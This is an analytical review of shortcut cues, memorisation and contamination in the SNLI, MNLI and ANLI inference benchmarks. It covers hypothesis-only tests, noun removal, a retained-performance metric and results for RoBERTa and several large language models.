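Nie and colleagues conclude that these test sets are so difficult that even the best models can't beat a guess based on the hypothesis. Even if they are right, the scores on R2 and R3 are weak evidence of better inference, since a model that sees only the hypothesis does almost as well. The full model may still work differently, because the two models could get similar totals by being right about different items. Comparing their answers item by item would help to settle this.

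The hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scores at or below chance on all three rounds of ANLI. Cues from the older datasets therefore don't help on ANLI, as expected if its writers had to fool models that relied on them. But a model can learn ANLI's own cues from its training set.

The annotations by Williams and colleagues suggest that a number in the hypothesis could be one cue that the label isn't neutral. In the R1 development set, numerical reasoning was needed for about 56% of the contradictions and 46% of the entailments, but only 21% of the neutral items. The difference is much smaller in R3, where hypothesis-only accuracy is also lowest. This is only a guess about what RoBERTa learned, because the annotations record the reasoning a person needs rather than the words in the hypothesis.

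A classifier can fail the hypothesis-only test because it was never trained on data containing the cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29% from two 27-billion-parameter language models and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple cues. If the models weren't trained on the benchmark's hypotheses, these scores are weak evidence about cues specific to it. RoBERTa also appeared unable to use the cues in ANLI until it was trained on ANLI. The SEA-NLI scores are also F1 values, which combine precision and recall. A model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would get an average F1 of about 17% over three balanced labels, so a score below 33% isn't surprising.

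### Writers absent from training

Cues can also come from the habits of individual writers. After training on all three rounds, BERT scored four to five points lower on examples by writers absent from its training data than on the whole test set, a gap that Nie and colleagues call negligible.

Stronger models show a similar gap. Before any ANLI training, RoBERTa scores 31.4% on the unfamiliar writers and 31.1% on the whole test. After training on all three rounds, it scores 49.7% and 53.7%. It gains 18.3 points on the unfamiliar writers and 22.6 on the whole test, so about four fifths of the gain carries over. For XLNet, the gap after training is 3.1 points.

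The whole test set includes the unfamiliar writers' examples too. If they make up a share $e$ of the test and the reported gap is $g$, the gap between unfamiliar and familiar writers is

$$\frac{g}{1-e}.$$

For RoBERTa, that would be 5.3 points if a quarter of the test came from unfamiliar writers, and 8 points if half did. The published results don't include $e$, but anyone could count it using the dataset field that marks these writers, which Potts (2020) explains in a Stanford course notebook.

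Writers who contributed nothing to the training data may still produce attacks like those in it. Williams and colleagues expect everyone who attacks the same model to converge on the kinds of reasoning it handles worst.

### Shared premises in ANLI

Within each ANLI round, the training and test examples very probably share premises. R1 has 2,080 passages for 18,946 examples, or about nine examples per passage. R2 and R3 have about 17 per passage. Nie and colleagues describe balancing the labels in the test set and reserving some writers for it, but they don't mention keeping its passages separate from those in the training set.

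The collection procedure makes overlap between the training and test sets hard to avoid. When a writer needs several tries, the successful attempt can go into the test set, but the failed ones can go only into the training set. In R2 and R3, the median verified attack took four tries. Unless the researchers removed such cases without saying so, the training set contains several earlier attempts at a typical test item from these rounds, written by the same person about the same passage and with the same intended label.

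A model could use this overlap without understanding the passage. If a writer made only small changes to a failed hypothesis, the model could recognise the earlier version and repeat its label. Even a hypothesis-only model could do this, because names and unusual phrases identify the passage. Some of RoBERTa's 46% on R2 may therefore come from remembering training examples rather than general cues such as negation.

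Writers who appear only in the test set can't have left failed attempts in the training data, so the gap of three to five points includes any benefit from those attempts as well as from familiar style. This suggests that neither has a very large effect. However, the subset doesn't control for training hypotheses that other people may have written about the same passages.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the overlap. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) describes a suitable method, which finds the most similar training item for each test item and averages the similarity scores. For ANLI, just counting identical passages would be a good start. Overlap doesn't affect Sinha and colleagues' tests of R1-trained models on R2, because R2 used a new set of passages.

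### Removing the nouns

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) kept both sentences and the original label but deleted every word of one part of speech, such as nouns, using a program to tag the words. If a model still gives the right label when the sentences no longer make sense, it must be relying on something other than their full meaning.

BERT-base scored 83.7% on ordinary MNLI pairs and 69.8% on pairs with the nouns removed. It correctly labelled the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a" as a contradiction. That answer is defensible, since "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the missing nouns were. It also correctly labelled "In the other, the beat the" and "The are a better" as neutral, though it is harder to see how BERT could infer anything from those words.

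The RoBERTa model trained on ANLI lost more accuracy. Removing nouns lowered its accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7% on R1, from 48.9% to 36.0% on R2 and from 44.4% to 32.4% on R3. Shuffling the words instead lowered it to between 33.8% and 36.0% on the three rounds.

High accuracy is a warning sign after these changes, though it can be a good sign after a TextFooler edit. A TextFooler edit that preserves the meaning also preserves the correct label, so a good model's answer should stay the same. Removing the nouns often destroys the information that determines the label, so a model whose answer stays the same may never have used that information. Neither of the two Talman papers reports human accuracy on pairs without nouns, so it is unclear how much accuracy the remaining words would justify.

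Talman and colleagues recommend word removal as one of four basic checks for new NLI datasets. The others are the hypothesis-only test, word shuffling, and swapping the premise with the hypothesis. Swapping should preserve contradictions but not most entailments.

### The share of performance retained

The raw losses are hard to compare. Removing nouns cost 14 points on MNLI and 12 on R3, but R3 accuracy was only 11 points above chance to begin with, so nothing was left. The 2026 study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis solves this by measuring how much of the performance above chance remains:

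$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\mathrm{pert}} - c}{s_{\mathrm{clean}} - c}.$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is accuracy on the original pairs, $s_{\mathrm{pert}}$ is accuracy on the altered ones and $c$ is chance. A value of 100 means no loss of accuracy, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing.

Their RoBERTa-base model scored 87.8% on MNLI and retained 72% without nouns. Its accuracy without nouns must then be about

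$$33.3 + 0.72 \times (87.8 - 33.3) \approx 72.5\%.$$

The measured figure was 72.8%, and the small difference comes from rounding. Applying the same formula to the 2021 results gives 72% for BERT on MNLI and slightly below zero for RoBERTa on R3.

Language models have another problem, which is that strange input often makes them give the same answer nearly every time. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of MNLI items. A model can do this even if its scores for the three labels still contain useful information. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for it by subtracting each label's average score over all items before choosing the highest. If $s(x,y)$ is the score for label $y$ on item $x$, and there are $N$ items, the corrected answer is

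$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \left[ s(x,y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} s(x',y) \right].$$

The correction does not use the correct labels, though it probably works best when the labels are about equally common, as they are in MNLI and ANLI. It raises DeepSeek's retained share on MNLI from 22% to 49%. Without it, the model would look much more dependent on nouns than it is.

### Results on MNLI and ANLI

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models alongside RoBERTa and other older models. The language models received instructions but no training on the task. ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

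| System | MNLI accuracy | MNLI retained without nouns | ANLI accuracy | ANLI retained without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
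| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The RoBERTa row covers two models, a base model trained on MNLI and Nie and colleagues' larger model trained on ANLI. The systems that answer directly retain 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. The lowest MNLI figure is probably too low because Mistral's answer scores weren't available for the correction.

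The 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3 have almost the same retained share on MNLI, although the 32B version is ten points more accurate on ANLI.

Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, retains nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say every other system retains at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but their figures for Mistral, Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek are below that ratio. The Grok result is weak evidence because it comes from one model, uses uncorrected answers and covers only 400 items per task. It could mean that reasoning models rely less on MNLI's cues, or that they are better at guessing the missing nouns.

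On unaltered ANLI items, Qwen and GPT-4o score 15 to 19 points higher than the RoBERTa trained on ANLI, although they received no ANLI training in this experiment. Qwen averages 75% over the three rounds but may not have passed the 70% ceiling that Madaan and colleagues found on R3 in 2024, because R3 is usually the hardest round. OLMo 3 32B, for example, scores 74% on R1 and 57% on R3 after the correction for answer bias.

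Deleting nouns removes more information from ANLI than from MNLI because ANLI's Wikipedia passages are full of names, and this difference can explain the contrast between the two benchmarks without involving cues. In the 2021 data, the deletion removed nearly five words from the average R1 hypothesis and fewer than three from the average MNLI one.

Without adverbs, the four open-weight models kept 82% to 84% of their performance on ANLI but only 73% to 77% on MNLI. With only nouns and verbs left, they kept 30% to 38% on MNLI. Putting adverbs back raised that by about 20 points, but raised the ANLI figure by only one to five. The tagging system counts "not" and "never" as adverbs, so this fits the idea that MNLI's labels depend heavily on negation. But negation is also part of a sentence's meaning, so a careful reader would also do worse without it.

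### Memorisation as an alternative

MNLI has been public since 2017, so language models may have seen its test items in training and recognised them even without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

The first test was to hide one word of an item and ask Qwen to fill it in. Qwen succeeded surprisingly often, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, Qwen recovered it 29% of the time on MNLI and 27% to 34% on the ANLI rounds. So Qwen doesn't seem to have memorised MNLI better than ANLI.

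The second check measured the probability the models assigned to each item's rarest tokens, since unusually high values suggest that a model has seen the text. The values were unusually high on R1 and R2 for OLMo 3 32B, but not for Qwen.

The third check was more direct, because OLMo's training data are public. A search of an earlier version of the data for matching runs of 13 words found 72% of R1's premises, 71% of R2's and 34% of R3's, but only 21% of MNLI's. It found only 1% to 4% of long hypotheses. The models had therefore been trained on many of the Wikipedia passages used in ANLI, but probably not on many of the test items.

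If exposure during training explained the retained accuracy, removing words should lower accuracy less on items whose premises appear in the training data. Of 80 comparisons between items with and without a premise found by a search of that data, only seven showed a clear difference, and not all in the same direction. Chance alone would produce about four. The search can't detect reworded copies, and only the companies that develop models such as GPT-4o can run it on those models' training data.

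Madaan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ordinary scores. They marked an item as contaminated if enough of its text consisted of eight-token runs that also appeared in the training data, then compared accuracy on all items with accuracy on the clean ones. For two Llama-style models they had trained themselves, contamination hardly raised the scores. The check is weak for ANLI because almost every item shared at least one such run with the training data and few clean items remained for comparison.

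### Cues on MNLI and on new items

To test the shortcut explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used their hypothesis-only classifier to divide MNLI into easy items, which it labelled correctly, and hard items, which it labelled incorrectly. OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. When only nouns and verbs were left, its score fell slightly more on the easy items. One would expect this if small words such as "not" carried the cues. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen showed the same pattern.

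The other models mostly didn't fit the prediction. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items without nouns, the opposite of what was predicted, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. The shortcut explanation is therefore well supported on MNLI for three models and unproven for the rest, which may have memorised MNLI or use cues that such a simple classifier can't detect.

The researchers then made new items that no tested model could have seen.

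1. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles and current-events pages written after 1 September 2026.
2. Two language models that weren't part of the test wrote hypotheses for these sentences in two styles. One followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.
3. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended label. The researchers kept an item only if every label it received matched and nobody had reported a problem.

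This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without the known cues, and 52 pairs made from successive versions of the same articles. The table shows the share of performance retained on the first two sets.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Nouns and verbs only, MNLI style | Nouns and verbs only, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
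| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | – | – |

Without nouns, all eight models retain more on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested retain less on the MNLI-style items. Memorisation can't explain either result, because the items are new. Without nouns, the easy MNLI-style items also lose 11 to 28 points less than the hard ones, and the difference is statistically clear for seven of the eight models.

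The reversal is the stronger result because the reversed gaps are 12 to 26 points. The gaps for DeepSeek, Grok, GPT-4o and Muse Glimmer are four to nine points, and each could be due to chance, since with about 150 items per style the sampling error on each retained share is around six points. Agreement among the eight models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same items.

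*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* is a preprint, and its new items have other weaknesses. Most have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer than the MNLI-style ones, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The MNLI-style items may exaggerate the problem, because the hypothesis-only classifier gets 65.5% of them right, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself.

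Even on the cue-free items, the models retain about half of their performance when nouns are removed, much more than on ANLI. Known hypothesis cues therefore explain only part of the remaining performance. The rest could come from other cues, or from words that still determine the answer. All eight models score 93% to 98% on the intact cue-free items, so they can label simple pairs correctly without the known cues.

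Prior knowledge may also help models answer correctly when part of the input is missing. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, five models kept 64% to 89% of their performance above chance without the evidence passages, although a classifier trained on the questions alone found no useful cues. The models had probably learned many of the answers already. Something similar may happen on ANLI, whose hypotheses often concern real people and films. Given only the hypothesis, GPT-4o retains 37% of its performance on ANLI and 26% on MNLI. It was not trained on ANLI in the experiment, so it could not have learned the dataset's cues there and may sometimes be judging the hypothesis from prior knowledge.

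### Before and after adversarial training

Neither Talman study compared a model before and after adversarial training. The results show how well a model can do on a benchmark without the full text, but not how much of a gain on that benchmark comes from better inference.

Nie and colleagues provide a more direct comparison using SNLI-Hard, the part of SNLI's test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. If training on ANLI made RoBERTa less dependent on SNLI's cues, its accuracy on SNLI-Hard should rise towards its accuracy on all of SNLI. It rose only from 84.5% to 84.7%, while accuracy on all of SNLI stayed at about 92.7%, so the gap remained about eight points. Part of the gap may exist because the SNLI-Hard items are harder in other ways, but there is no sign that training on human attacks stopped the model from relying on SNLI's cues.

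Low accuracy after word removal doesn't show that ANLI is free of shortcuts either, because the deleted words may have carried them. On R2, the hypothesis-only RoBERTa scores 46%, but the full model scores only about 35% when both sentences lose their nouns. Names and topics could be the useful cues in ANLI, especially if the training data includes other hypotheses about the same passage, and deleting the nouns would remove those cues.

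Shuffling changes the order of the words but keeps every word, so a model that relied only on individual words should do about as well as before. The full RoBERTa instead fell from 48.9% to 33.8% on R2, even though a classifier that sees only words and word pairs from the hypothesis gets at least 42%. The 2021 study didn't correct for answer bias, which may account for some of the fall. But the result suggests that RoBERTa was using more than individual words, even on the rounds where it barely beats a model that can't see the premise.
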